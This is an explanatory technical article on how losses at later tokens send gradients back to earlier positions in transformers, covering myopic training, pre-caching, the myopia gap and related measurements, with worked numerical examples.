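# Gradient Flow from Later-Token Losses and Myopic Training in Transformers

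## How a transformer is trained on every position at once

In myopic training, each of a language model's prediction errors adjusts only the computation at the position where it occurred. In standard training, an error in predicting the tenth word of a sentence also adjusts what the network computes at the second, fifth and ninth words, because the network used those computations to predict the tenth. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) formalized myopic training and measured how much worse a model performs without those adjustments to earlier positions. The size of that drop in performance bears on whether a model that is producing one word is also preparing for the words after it.

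### Tokens, positions and layers

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for" and the most likely next word is "all", with a probability of 0.44. The model writes text by picking a word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

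A transformer processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie." This sentence could be split into its 36 characters or its seven words. Practical systems fall between the two, using a fixed vocabulary that includes common fragments such as "ing" and "pre" and keeps frequent words whole. The example here is the same sentence, with each word counted as one token and the full stop left out.

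A position is one place in the token sequence, together with the computation the model does there. "Makes" is at position 3. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for "makes" and adds a second vector that encodes its place in the sequence. Without the second vector, the model could not tell one word order from another. A stack of layers then revises the sum. The vector at a position after a given layer is that position's hidden state at that layer. One of the smaller networks trained in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each, so our seven-word sentence would produce 84 hidden states after the initial lookup, one for each word at each layer. A final step converts the last layer's hidden state at each position into probabilities for the next token.

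Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, followed by a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already at that position, which is why many papers call this running sum through the layers a "residual stream".

### Causal attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Its attention mechanism multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to produce three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query and the keys determine how much weight each position gets, and the mechanism uses those weights to combine the values. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents this operation as a soft dictionary lookup, which returns a blend of values weighted by how well their keys match, rather than the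 one value whose key matches.

Take position 3 again. The model multiplies the query at "makes" with the keys at "My", "grandma" and "makes" to get three scores, and divides them by the square root of the key's length to keep them in a workable range. Suppose the scores come out as 0, 2 and 1. The softmax function (raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the total) converts them into weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, which sum to one. The output at "makes" is then

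0.09 × value("My") + 0.67 × value("grandma") + 0.24 × value("makes").

A real layer does this several times in parallel, with separate matrices each time; the original transformer had eight such "heads".

The four words after "makes" contribute nothing to the hidden states at that position. Before the softmax, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so its weight is exactly zero. Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, writes out the resulting pattern. The first position can only take its own value, with weight one; the second mixes two values, the third mixes three, and the last has access to the whole sequence. The hidden states at "makes" would therefore be identical if the sentence continued "makes a terrible mess".

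Stacking layers gives one position more ways to influence another. "Apple" can attend to "makes" directly. It can also attend to "best", whose hidden state already contains information from "makes" because "best" attended to it one layer earlier. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) note in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* that information can move between positions only through attention, which makes it practical to block the training signal between positions without changing anything else.

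### One loss for every position

A model generates text one token at a time. In training, the whole text is already available, so the model can predict the next token at every position in a single pass. The mask prevents each position from using later tokens, so the model can't copy the answers from the input. The targets are the input shifted by one place, so the target at "My" is "grandma", the target at "grandma" is "makes", and so on. Seven words give six targets because nothing follows "pie".

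The usual score for a prediction is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. A model that was certain and right would have a loss of zero. With invented but not unreasonable probabilities, the sentence might score like this:

| Position | Target | Probability of the target | Loss (nats) |
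|---|---|---|---|
| My | grandma | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| grandma | makes | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| makes | the | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| the | best | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| best | apple | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| apple | pie | 0.8 | 0.22 |

Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss, which is about 17.26 nats here. Phuong and Hutter sum the losses, as do Wu and colleagues. Monea and colleagues also divide by the number of predictions, which only rescales the training signal. Each row concerns only one token. The loss at "best" depends on the probability of "apple" and would be the same whatever came after "apple".

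The rows share the same weights, the learned numbers in the model's matrices. The matrix that produces the query at "My" also produces the query at "apple", and the feed-forward network in a given layer is the same at all seven positions, though it differs from layer to layer. An exception is that some models learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence. Any change to the shared weights that helps the model predict "pie" at "apple" therefore alters the computation at every other position too, for better or worse.

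Papers usually report the average loss per token, in this case 2.876 nats, or else the perplexity, which is *e* raised to that average:

perplexity = exp(cross-entropy in nats).

The perplexity for our sentence is about 17.7, which loosely means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17.7 equally likely tokens each time. Since exp(L + d) = exp(L) × exp(d), adding d to the loss multiplies the perplexity by exp(d), whatever the initial loss. An increase of 0.01 nats therefore raises the perplexity by about 1 percent, and an increase of 0.69 nats doubles it. Two of the models that Wu and colleagues trained, which were the same size but trained by different methods, had losses of 3.28 and 3.40. Their perplexities are 26.6 and 30.0, a ratio of exp(0.12), or about 1.13. Such comparisons only make sense between models tested on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

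### Backpropagation and stop-gradient

Reducing the total loss requires calculating, for each weight, how quickly the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on new text. Most developers use a refinement such as the Adam optimizer, which adapts its steps to recent gradients.

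Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting from the losses and working backward through the operations of the forward pass. At each operation, it multiplies the incoming gradient by that operation's derivative. Where a value fed into several operations, it adds the gradients that return from each. Boué derives this by hand for an attention layer. The gradient arriving at the layer's output splits into one branch through the values and another through the attention weights, and the second branch splits again into queries and keys. All three branches lead back to the layer's input hidden states, where their gradients are added.

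For example, suppose that *h*, one number in the hidden state at "grandma", affects the total loss by two routes. Raising *h* by a tiny amount raises the loss by twice that amount through the first route and lowers it by three times that amount through the second. Backpropagation adds these effects and returns 2 − 3 = −1. Raising *h* lowers the loss overall, so training will adjust the weights to make *h* larger.

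A stop-gradient blocks the returning signal along one of these routes. In the forward pass, the value goes through unchanged, so the loss stays the same. In the backward pass, the procedure treats that value as a constant, so no signal passes back through it. With a stop-gradient on the second route, the signal reaching *h* is 2 instead of −1, and training now makes *h* smaller. The computation along the second route still uses *h* but no longer affects how training changes it. Deleting the connection would also remove the information that *h* provides to that computation.

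Programmers usually get this effect by "detaching" a copy of a value from the record that backpropagation follows, and Wu and colleagues do this with the hidden states of earlier positions. Detaching can also be used to measure how much a route contributes to the gradient. Rofin and colleagues compute the gradient once with the route open and once with it closed, then subtract the second result from the first. In the example, the second route contributes −1 − 2 = −3.

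### Linear probes

Gradients describe what training encourages. To find out what a hidden state contains after training, researchers often leave the model unchanged and fit a linear probe, which is a linear function that predicts some property, such as the previous token, from the hidden state. If the probe does well on new text, the hidden state carries information about that property in an easily readable form. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) examined a standard transformer in which the loss of a probe for the previous token rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, the last layer. The previous token therefore became much harder to read from the hidden state just before the model made its prediction.

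A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information the probe extracts. For example, if a model expects "apple" after "best", a probe could predict "pie" two words ahead from the hidden state at "best" with fair success, simply because "pie" often follows "apple". The probe may also compute information that the model itself never worked out. This risk grows with the power of the probe, which is one reason to keep probes linear.

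So a hidden state may contain information about later tokens for several reasons, and the training objective alone does not determine which one applies. Monea and colleagues describe two roles for every hidden state in a standard transformer. The hidden state at "grandma" helps predict "makes", and it also supplies keys and values that all five later positions can read. Only the first role has a loss at that position. This raises the question of whether each position computes only for the one token that its loss scores.

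## How the loss on a later token changes computation at earlier positions

Standard training adjusts the computation at each position to reduce the loss on later predictions as well as the prediction made there. In "My grandma makes", the gradient from an error at "makes" flows back through attention and changes how the model computes at "My" and "grandma", even if it predicted the next token well at both positions.

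### One copy of the weights per position

This effect is hard to see in an ordinary gradient because all positions use the same weights. A change to a shared matrix might improve the prediction at "grandma", or it might improve the prediction at "makes" through the hidden state at "grandma", and the total gradient adds the two effects together. Wu and colleagues separate them by imagining that each position has its own copy of every weight, with θ₁ at the first position, θ₂ at the second, and so on. The copies have the same values, so the model's predictions stay the same, but we can now ask how a particular loss would respond if only the copy at "grandma" changed.

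Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j and L for the sum of all n losses. Because of the causal mask, ℓⱼ depends only on the copies θ₁ to θⱼ, and its derivative with respect to any later copy is zero. Tying the copies back together means that they all move at once, and the chain rule then adds up their separate effects:

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with i running from 1 to n and j running from i to n.

The same rule gives the derivative of θ². If we write θ² as θ₁ × θ₂, the derivative is θ₂ with respect to the first copy and θ₁ with respect to the second. When both copies equal θ, these derivatives add up to 2θ.

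Laid out in a grid, the terms form a triangle. These are the ones for the first three positions of the example sentence:

| Weights used at | Loss at "My" | Loss at "grandma" | Loss at "makes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | own-loss | future-loss | future-loss |
| grandma | 0 | own-loss | future-loss |
| makes | 0 | 0 | own-loss |

The diagonal entries, where j = i, are the own-loss gradient, which is the training signal a position's computation receives from its own next-token loss. The entries where j > i are the future-loss gradient, which is the signal the same computation receives from losses at later positions. Wu and colleagues call these the "off-diagonal" terms. Monea and colleagues derive the same sum, divided by the number of predictions, and label its two parts "prediction" and "state".

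The full sentence has six losses, which makes six own-loss terms and fifteen future-loss terms. "My" receives five of the future-loss terms, and "Apple" receives none because no prediction comes after it.

Each ℓⱼ in this derivation is an average over the training text. Because the mask hides the continuation, texts that continue with "makes the best apple pie" and "lives in Ohio" both adjust the same computation at "grandma". Training on future losses can therefore favor only information at "grandma" that helps on average across possible continuations. The more varied those continuations are, the less the computation can specialize.

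### A model with one weight

A model with two positions and a single weight w illustrates the arithmetic. The hidden state at position t is hₜ = wxₜ, where xₜ is the input. The prediction is h₁ at position 1 and h₂ + ½h₁ at position 2, where ½ represents a fixed attention weight. The inputs are 2 and 1, the targets are 2 and 3, and the loss is half the squared error.

With w = 1, the hidden states are 2 and 1, and both predictions come out as 2. Position 1 is exactly right and has a loss of zero. Position 2 is too low by 1 and has a loss of 0.5. Giving each position its own copy of the weight, w₁ and w₂, produces three terms:

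- Loss 1 with respect to w₁: the error is 0, so the gradient is 0 × 2 = 0.
- Loss 2 with respect to w₂: the error is −1 and the input is 1, so the gradient is −1.
- Loss 2 with respect to w₁: the error of −1 passes back through the ½ and then through the input of 2, so the gradient is −1 × ½ × 2 = −1.

Position 1's own prediction needs no correction, but loss 2 still gives position 1 a gradient of −1, because a larger h₁ would bring prediction 2 closer to its target. The full gradient is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. A stop-gradient on h₁ where position 2 uses it removes the third term and leaves a myopic gradient of −1. The table shows one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1.

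| Update | w | Prediction 1 (target 2) | Prediction 2 (target 3) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Full gradient | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.26 |
| Myopic gradient | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.34 |

The full update raises the loss of prediction 1 from 0 to 0.08 but cuts the loss of prediction 2 from 0.50 to 0.18. This is an improvement if the objective is the total loss, which falls from 0.50 to 0.26.

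The myopic update also disturbs prediction 1, even though it contains no signal sent back from position 2 to position 1. Correcting the error at position 2 raised w, which position 1 also uses. If the positions had separate weights, the myopic step would have left w₁ at 1 and prediction 1 exact, while raising w₂ to 1.1. Myopic training blocks the signal that passes through hidden states, but a weight change made for one position still takes effect at all of them. Rofin and colleagues call this influence through shared weights circuit sharing, and they trace some of the features that models learn to it.

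The difference between 0.26 and 0.34 means little, because in a model with only one weight, doubling the length of the myopic step would have given the same result as the full step. But the two gradients reach zero at different values of w, so the myopic model still has a higher loss after training to convergence. This difference in loss is called the myopia gap.

### The routes through values and keys

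In a transformer, an attention weight computed from queries and keys replaces the fixed ½, so the signal can reach an earlier position in two ways. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) write out both for a single attention head in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*.

The route through the values is the simpler one. Let a(t, s) be the attention weight that position t gives to position s, and let g(t) be the gradient arriving at the head's output at t. Then

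gradient at value(s) = Σ a(t, s) × g(t), summed over t from s onward.

Each value receives a gradient in proportion to its attention weight in the forward pass. In the earlier example, "makes" gave weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 to "My", "grandma" and itself. For simplicity, we can treat values as single numbers and set g to −1 at "makes", which means that a higher output would lower the loss. The values at "My", "grandma" and "makes" then receive gradients of −0.09, −0.67 and −0.24.

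The route through the keys concerns how much weight each position gets. Raising the score of "grandma" moves the blended output toward the value at "grandma" and away from the others, so the gradient on that score is

a(t, s) × g(t) · (value(s) − output(t)).

Let the three values be 0, 1 and 0. The output at "makes" is then 0.67, and the gradient on the score of "grandma" is 0.67 × (−1) × (1 − 0.67), or about −0.22. The scores of "My" and "makes" receive about +0.06 and +0.16. The three gradients sum to zero because softmax can only give weight to one position by taking it from others. The gradient on each key is its score's gradient times the query at "makes", divided by the square root of the key's dimension. Training will change the key at "grandma" to match this query better.

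Both formulas contain the factor a(t, s), so when a later position gives an earlier one almost no weight, almost no gradient flows back, however useful the earlier position's information might have been. When one position has all the weight, the output equals that position's value, so the difference in the key formula is zero and only the value receives a gradient.

Unlike keys and values, the query at "grandma" is not read directly by later positions, because it determines only what "grandma" itself gathers. It can still receive gradient from later-token losses if a later position reads the result in a higher layer. The query at the first position of a text receives no gradient, because that position can only attend to itself, with a weight of one whatever the query is.

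The effect of myopic training depends on where the gradient is cut. When "makes" attends to "grandma", the model multiplies the hidden state at "grandma" by the key and value matrices, and one could count that multiplication as part of the computation at either position. Wu and colleagues count it as part of the computation at "makes". Their code detaches the hidden state at "grandma" before multiplying, so the loss at "makes" still trains the key and value matrices used in that step, but no gradient reaches the hidden state. Rofin and colleagues describe the cut as coming after the keys and values. Taken literally, this also prevents the loss at "makes" from training the matrices through its attention to "grandma", so they learn only from positions attending to themselves. This is a stricter restriction, so a drop in performance measured under one version may not hold under the other.

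### Several hops, and none from the last layer

The gradient from a later token's loss can reach an earlier position directly or through positions in between. The loss at "apple", where the model predicts "pie", can reach "makes" directly. It can also pass to "best" in one layer and from "best" to "makes" in a lower layer, if "best" attended to "makes" in the lower layer and "apple" attended to "best" in the higher one. Wu and colleagues express the whole future-loss gradient between two positions as a sum over all such chains. There are four from "apple" back to "makes": direct, through "the", through "best", and through both. The number doubles with each additional position in between, but the model's depth limits the length of a chain because each hop uses one layer's attention. Long chains also tend to be weak. If "apple" gives "best" a weight of 0.5 and "best" gives "makes" a weight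 of 0.4, the attention weights alone reduce the gradient through the values to a fifth of its size. Myopic training has to detach earlier positions in every layer to block the future-loss gradient completely.

The last layer's output at a given position receives no gradient from the losses on later tokens. Each layer computes its keys and values from the hidden states that enter it, so the last layer's attention uses the output of the layer below. The last layer's own output is used only in the final step, which turns it into probabilities for the next token. In the notation of Rofin and colleagues, the prediction at position i is a function only of the last hidden state at position i. The last hidden state at "grandma" therefore receives a gradient only from the loss at "grandma", as does the output of the last feed-forward network at that position.

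In a 12-layer model, eleven more layers of attention can read the hidden state that leaves layer 1, but only one can read what leaves layer 11. Any computation that helps later positions therefore has to happen below the last layer. This fits the earlier probe result that the previous token became harder to read toward the last layer, though a model could also discard that information because it no longer helped predict the next token.

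### The size of the two gradients in Pythia-410M

Wu and colleagues found that the own-loss (myopic) gradient of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, was consistently larger than the future-loss part over the course of training, even though future-loss terms are far more numerous. A text with 64 predictions has 64 own-loss terms and 2,016 future-loss terms. Using checkpoints that the model's developers saved throughout training and released, they computed the total gradient and subtracted the myopic gradient to get the future-loss part. They then compared the norms of the two parts, meaning their lengths as vectors.

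The attention formulas help explain why counting the loss terms is misleading. In one head, the attention weights each position assigns sum to one. Over n positions they sum to n, so the average position receives a total weight of one from all the positions that attend to it, including itself. Two thousand future-loss terms therefore mostly carry small weights, and terms that point in different directions partly cancel. The own-loss signal, by contrast, also has a direct path down through all the layers at its own position, where no attention weight shrinks it. The way Wu and colleagues divide the gradient also contributes. They assign the key and value matrices to the attending position, so their own-loss gradient includes everything those matrices learn about reading earlier positions.

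Wu and colleagues conclude that the immediate next-token prediction dominates training. The measurement supports this for the size of the training signal in one model, but it is weaker evidence about what the model ends up computing. For example, if two weights have an own-loss gradient of (3, 0) and a future-loss gradient of (0, 2), the future-loss gradient is smaller, but it alone changes the second weight, which myopic training would leave unchanged. With the Adam optimizer, the smaller size would matter even less, because Adam divides each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients. Measuring how much the future-loss gradient matters requires a model trained without it.

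### Where the signal piles up

The weight averages one per position but is distributed very unevenly. In many attention heads, a large share of the weight goes to the first token of the text, almost regardless of what that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that softmax requires every head to assign its full weight somewhere, so a head with nothing useful to add can assign it to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

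Since attention weights also carry the training signal back, Chen and colleagues expected gradients to collect where attention does. They use a standard criterion under which a head has a sink at the first token if the first 64 positions give that token an average weight above 0.3. Their combined weight is then more than 19, of which only 1 comes from the token attending to itself. The size of the resulting gradient depends on how similar the gradients from later positions are. If 100 of these positions each give the first token a weight of 0.5, any component their gradients share adds up to 50 times its original size, while independent random components add up to only about 5 times theirs.

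They measured the effect by comparing the size of the gradient at the first token with the average over the next 31 tokens, at the point where hidden states enter each attention layer. They did this for models of 0.1 to 1 billion parameters they trained themselves and for four released models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The median ratio across layers was typically between 10 and 100. Most of the excess came through the values and a smaller part through the keys, while the query gradient at the first token was exactly zero, as the formula requires. For the released models, they computed the gradients on a sample of text after training had finished, so these may differ from the gradients in the original training runs.

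Chen and colleagues then tested whether this concentration changes what the model computes at the first token. Hidden states there often contain a few extremely large numbers, known as massive activations. They explain these with RMSNorm, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size before a layer uses it. During backpropagation, RMSNorm shrinks the gradient roughly in proportion to the hidden state's size. A very large hidden state therefore keeps an oversized gradient from reaching the layers below, and training might produce one for that reason.

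If so, weakening the gradient by other means should shrink the massive activations. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by a factor that is near one for long vectors and near zero for short ones. This reduces both the value and the gradient passing back through it. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the median gradient ratio fell from about 40 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained, but the massive activations became much smaller. Because V-scale also alters the forward pass, Chen and colleagues trained a control model that used a stop-gradient construction to modify only the gradient and leave the values unchanged. The massive activations shrank in that model too.

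The control changed only the signal returning through attention, so it is good evidence that this signal shapes the computation at an early position. It does not perfectly isolate the gradient from future losses, because the gradient summed at a value vector includes the position's own term, and V-scale weakens the gradient through short value vectors wherever they occur. But when thousands of later positions attend to a token, nearly all of the attention weight on it comes from them. The experiments cover only dense models similar to Llama, and Chen and colleagues do not rule out that the data, the optimizer or numerical precision also play a part.

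A strong gradient at the first token does not show that the model stores useful predictions there. Heads attend to a sink largely when they have little information to gather, and in this case training produced an unusually large vector that limits gradients. The size of the gradient a position receives from later losses does not measure how much information the position prepares for later tokens.

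### The later tokens are fixed

In pretraining, the model learns from existing text, so it isn't rewarded for steering the text toward words that are easy to predict. Suppose that at "best" the model gives "cherry" a probability of 0.9. The next input is still "apple", because that is the next word in the text. The prediction at "best" adds to the loss there but has no effect on which tokens the model will have to predict afterward.

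Later losses depend on the hidden states at "best" below the last layer, but not on the probabilities the model assigned there, because no later position reads the last layer's output. So the future-loss gradient can make the hidden states at "best" more informative for "apple", but it cannot push the model to predict "cherry" in order to get a simpler continuation.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that training favors accurate predictions across the whole text because gradients flow through attention. It treats this as separate from whether a model is "consequence-blind", which roughly means indifferent to what its outputs bring about. When a trained model generates text, its outputs become input for later positions, but no pretraining loss applies then. Reinforcement learning on text the model has written differs because an early word can change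 everything that follows, and the reward may depend on the result.

Pretraining can make the current prediction somewhat worse in order to improve later ones. The full update did this in the two-position example when it moved prediction 1 from 2.0 to 2.4, while the targets stayed at 2 and 3.

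## Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

Later positions often benefit from what a transformer computed at earlier ones, and Wu and colleagues propose two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes information at a position because later positions will use it, even though it does not help that position's own prediction. Breadcrumbs are information the model computes for a position's own prediction that also happens to help at later positions. Only pre-caching needs the future-loss gradient, so training a model without that gradient should show how much pre-caching matters.

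### Three examples

Suppose the training text consists of receipts such as "3, 5, 2, 4, total 14", with unrelated prices. The sum so far doesn't help predict the next price. If the model keeps a running sum at each price anyway, it is pre-caching, and only the loss at "total" trains it to do so. The model could also wait until "total", attend to all four prices and add them there, but it would then have to do all the adding in the layers of one position.

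The sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie and serves it warm" illustrates breadcrumbs. To predict "makes" rather than "make" at "grandma", the model has to determine that the subject is singular. The same information helps it predict "serves" rather than "serve" at "and". The gradient from the loss at "grandma" is enough to train this computation, even though the later prediction also benefits from it.

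Many cases fall between pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In "The nurse thanked the pilot because she had landed the plane", the word after "she" is "had", which is fairly likely whoever "she" is. Working out that "she" is the pilot helps slightly with that prediction and much more with the next one, "landed". The loss at "she" therefore rewards a rough guess about who "she" is, and the model might never improve on that guess without the future-loss gradient from "had".

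Whether later positions attend to earlier ones doesn't matter in any of these examples, since they do so in a myopic model too. Such a model can look up the word "grandma" from any later position because the word's identity is in the hidden state before the first layer. Pre-caching also doesn't imply intention. Wu and colleagues put "deliberately" in quotation marks when they define it, and pre-caching differs from breadcrumbs in which losses trained the computation.

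### What makes a model myopic

The definition is simplest when each position has its own copy of the weights. As before, ℓᵢ is the loss at position i, averaged over the training text, and it depends on the copies θ₁ to θᵢ. A model with weights θ̃₁, …, θ̃ₙ is myopic if, at every position i,

θ̃ᵢ minimizes ℓᵢ(θ̃₁, …, θ̃ᵢ₋₁, θᵢ) over all choices of θᵢ.

Position 1 gets the weights that are best for prediction 1. Position 2 then gets the weights that are best for prediction 2, with the hidden states from position 1 held fixed, and so on for each later position.

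In the two-position example from the last section, prediction 1 is 2w₁ and prediction 2 is w₂ + w₁, with targets of 2 and 3. The myopic choice for position 1 is w₁ = 1, which makes prediction 1 exact. Setting w₂ = 2 then makes prediction 2 exact too, so the total loss is zero and standard training can't improve on it.

The obvious definition fails for real transformers because they share one set of weights across positions. Setting all the copies equal and minimizing the summed loss Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ, …, θ) is standard training. The shared θ also determines the earlier hidden states, so the minimum depends partly on how those states help later predictions. Minimizing a single position's loss has the same problem. In the example, loss 2 alone is lowest at w = 1.5. This value makes prediction 2 exact partly by raising the hidden state at position 1, which also makes prediction 1 equal 3 instead of 2.

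Wu and colleagues therefore hold the past fixed while the present varies. With shared weights, θ̃ is myopic if

θ̃ minimizes Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over all choices of θ.

The weights θ̃ appear on both sides of the condition. They produce the earlier hidden states that each position reads, and they must also be the best weights for making the current predictions from those hidden states. Some positions may do worse than they could with their own weights, since the condition applies only to the sum of the losses over positions.

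To apply this to the example, let v be the weight that produced the past and w the weight in use at the current position. The sum to minimize over w is

½(2w − 2)² + ½(w + v − 3)²,

which is lowest at w = (7 − v)/5. If the past came from v = 1.25, the best current weight is 1.15. Putting 1.15 in as the past gives 1.17, then 1.166, and the values settle at 7/6, or about 1.167, where the past and current weights agree. This is the example's only myopic solution.

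### The myopia gap

The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best model without the myopia constraint. It can't be negative, because the unconstrained models include every myopic model.

With one shared weight, standard training reaches its minimum total loss of 1/4 (0.250) at w = 1.25. The loss at w = 7/6 is 5/18 (about 0.278), so the gap is 1/36 (about 0.028). The last row of this table is for the local myopia bonus, explained below.

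| Model | Weight | Prediction 1 (target 2) | Prediction 2 (target 3) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights, myopic or standard | 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Shared weight, standard | 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.250 |
| Shared weight, myopic | 1.167 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0.278 |
| New weight reading the standard model's past | 1.15 | 2.30 | 2.40 | 0.225 |

The gap disappears with separate weights, so in this example it comes entirely from using the same weight at both positions. A language model is less constrained because it has millions of weights, but it still uses the same ones at every position. Part of a positive gap can therefore come from competition for shared weights, even without anything as distinct as a running sum.

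Wu and colleagues use the gap to decide between the two explanations. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the gap is small. If it isn't, they call the model pre-caching. They stress that which explanation holds depends on the combination of architecture and data. A network with enough layers to add up a whole receipt at the word "total" might have almost no gap on text where a shallower network has a large one.

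This use of "pre-caching" does not quite match the receipt example. Suppose the network has so many spare neurons that keeping a running sum does not harm its prediction of the next price. Weights that keep the sum then have the same own loss as weights that don't, so both can satisfy the definition of a myopic model. The myopia gap compares the standard model with the *best* myopic one, which keeps the sum. The gap could therefore be zero even though the network keeps the sum only for a later position.

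Training a myopic model would probably give a different result, because the own-loss gradient does not favor weights that keep the sum. The trained model would do worse at "total" than a standard model, which would show up as a gap. The measured gap can therefore include pre-caching that does not make the current prediction worse, which the gap as defined excludes. Every published gap is a measured one, including the 0.12 nats between the two models of equal size mentioned earlier.

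### Bonus and malus

Making a model myopic has two effects on the loss. Each position can use all its computation for its own prediction, which lowers the loss at that position. Later positions lose any information that earlier positions would have computed for them, which raises the loss at those later positions. Wu and colleagues call these effects the myopia bonus and the myopia malus.

To define them, they use separate weights and make the positions myopic one at a time. Start with the best unconstrained model. Replace the weights at position 1 with the myopic ones, then choose the weights at all later positions again to minimize the total loss. Do the same at position 2, and continue to the end. When position i becomes myopic, its own loss changes by cᵢ, which is zero or negative, and the losses after it change by dᵢ in total, which is zero or positive. Adding up the steps gives

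myopia gap = Σᵢ (cᵢ + dᵢ).

Each cᵢ + dᵢ is at least zero, because the step replaces an unconstrained choice with a constrained one.

The gap alone doesn't determine the size of the bonus and the malus. Suppose a position has room for only one of two features. One would lower its own loss by 0.30 nats, and the other would lower later losses by 0.31. Standard training favors the feature that helps later. In a myopic model, the position computes the other one, which gives a bonus of −0.30, a malus of +0.31 and a gap of 0.01. Now suppose a single feature serves both purposes almost perfectly, so that myopic training lowers the position's own loss by 0.01 and raises later losses by 0.02. The gap is again 0.01, but preparing for later tokens now raises the standard model's loss on the current token by only 0.01 nats, compared with 0.30 in the first case.

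A small gap therefore shows that a model *could* do about as well without pre-caching, but not that a particular trained model avoids it. The two solutions in the first case perform almost equally well, so standard training could produce either.

The same two effects appear in the shared-weight example, although the formal split there is more complicated. Going from w = 1.25 to w = 7/6 lowers loss 1 by 0.069, from 0.125 to 0.056, and raises loss 2 by 0.097, from 0.125 to 0.222. The net increase is the gap of 0.028.

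Measuring every bonus separately is impractical because each needs its own optimization, which for a language model means a full training run. The number of runs grows with the length of the text, so the 64-token sequences in the language experiments of Wu and colleagues would require dozens of runs.

### The local myopia bonus

A cheaper quantity can be measured for one trained model. Take a model with weights θ\* and leave the hidden states it produced for the past unchanged. Then find the weights θ that make the best current predictions from them. The local myopia bonus is the resulting drop in loss:

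max over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ\*, …, θ\*) − ℓᵢ(θ\*, …, θ\*, θ)].

The local bonus can't be negative, because θ = θ\* is allowed and gives zero. It is zero when θ\* already satisfies the shared-weight definition of a myopic model. It is expressed as a positive improvement, unlike the bonuses cᵢ above, which are negative changes in loss.

In the example, the standard model has w = 1.25 and produces a hidden state of 2.5 at position 1. With that state fixed, the best weight for the current predictions is 1.15, which lowers the total loss from 0.250 to 0.225. The local myopia bonus is the difference, 0.025. This improvement requires two sets of weights. If the model used 1.15 everywhere, the hidden state at position 1 would fall to 2.3, prediction 2 would fall with it, and the total loss would rise to 0.290.

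Wu and colleagues estimate the bonus for a language model by training a second network of the same architecture from scratch. At each position, this network computes its own hidden states for the current token but takes the past from the frozen standard model. In the main text, they say it uses the frozen model's past hidden states, but in the appendix they say it uses the frozen model's past keys and values. If the keys and values themselves are frozen, the new network can't learn its own way of extracting information from past hidden states. It would then have less freedom than the definition allows, so the estimate would tend to be too low. Incomplete training of the second network would also make the estimate too low.

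The local bonus measures how much preparing for later tokens worsens the current prediction, not how much preparation takes place. The network with spare neurons that keeps a running sum without hurting its current predictions would have a local bonus of zero for that feature, since dropping the sum would not improve any of those predictions.

### When myopic descent finds a myopic model

Removing the future-loss gradient changes the direction of each training step, and it is not obvious that repeated steps lead to a model that meets the definition. Unlike standard gradient descent, myopic descent with shared weights does not go downhill on one fixed function, because each step improves the current predictions for a given past but also changes that past.

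Wu and colleagues prove that it works under three conditions. Write f(θ̃, θ) for the sum Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ), with past weights θ̃ and current weights θ. Myopic descent takes the gradient of f with respect to the current weights only, then updates both together:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇f, with the gradient taken in the second argument at θ̃ = θ = θ(t).

If f is strongly convex, smooth and forward-biased, there is a step size η for which these updates converge to a myopic model.

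Strong convexity means that the function curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, like a bowl, so it has exactly one minimum. Formally, for some σ > 0 and any two points x and y,

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (y − x) + (σ/2)‖y − x‖².

Smoothness means the gradient can't change too abruptly. If two points are a distance r apart, their gradients differ by at most Lr for some constant L. Without this bound, a step size that works in one region could overshoot badly in another.

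Forward bias is a condition specific to this theorem. Roughly, it requires that the model depend more on the weights used at the current position than on those used at earlier positions. The proof adds the effects that changing the current weights and changing the past weights have on the myopic gradient. If the effect of the current weights dominates, each update brings runs from any two starting points closer together, so all runs converge to the same weights.

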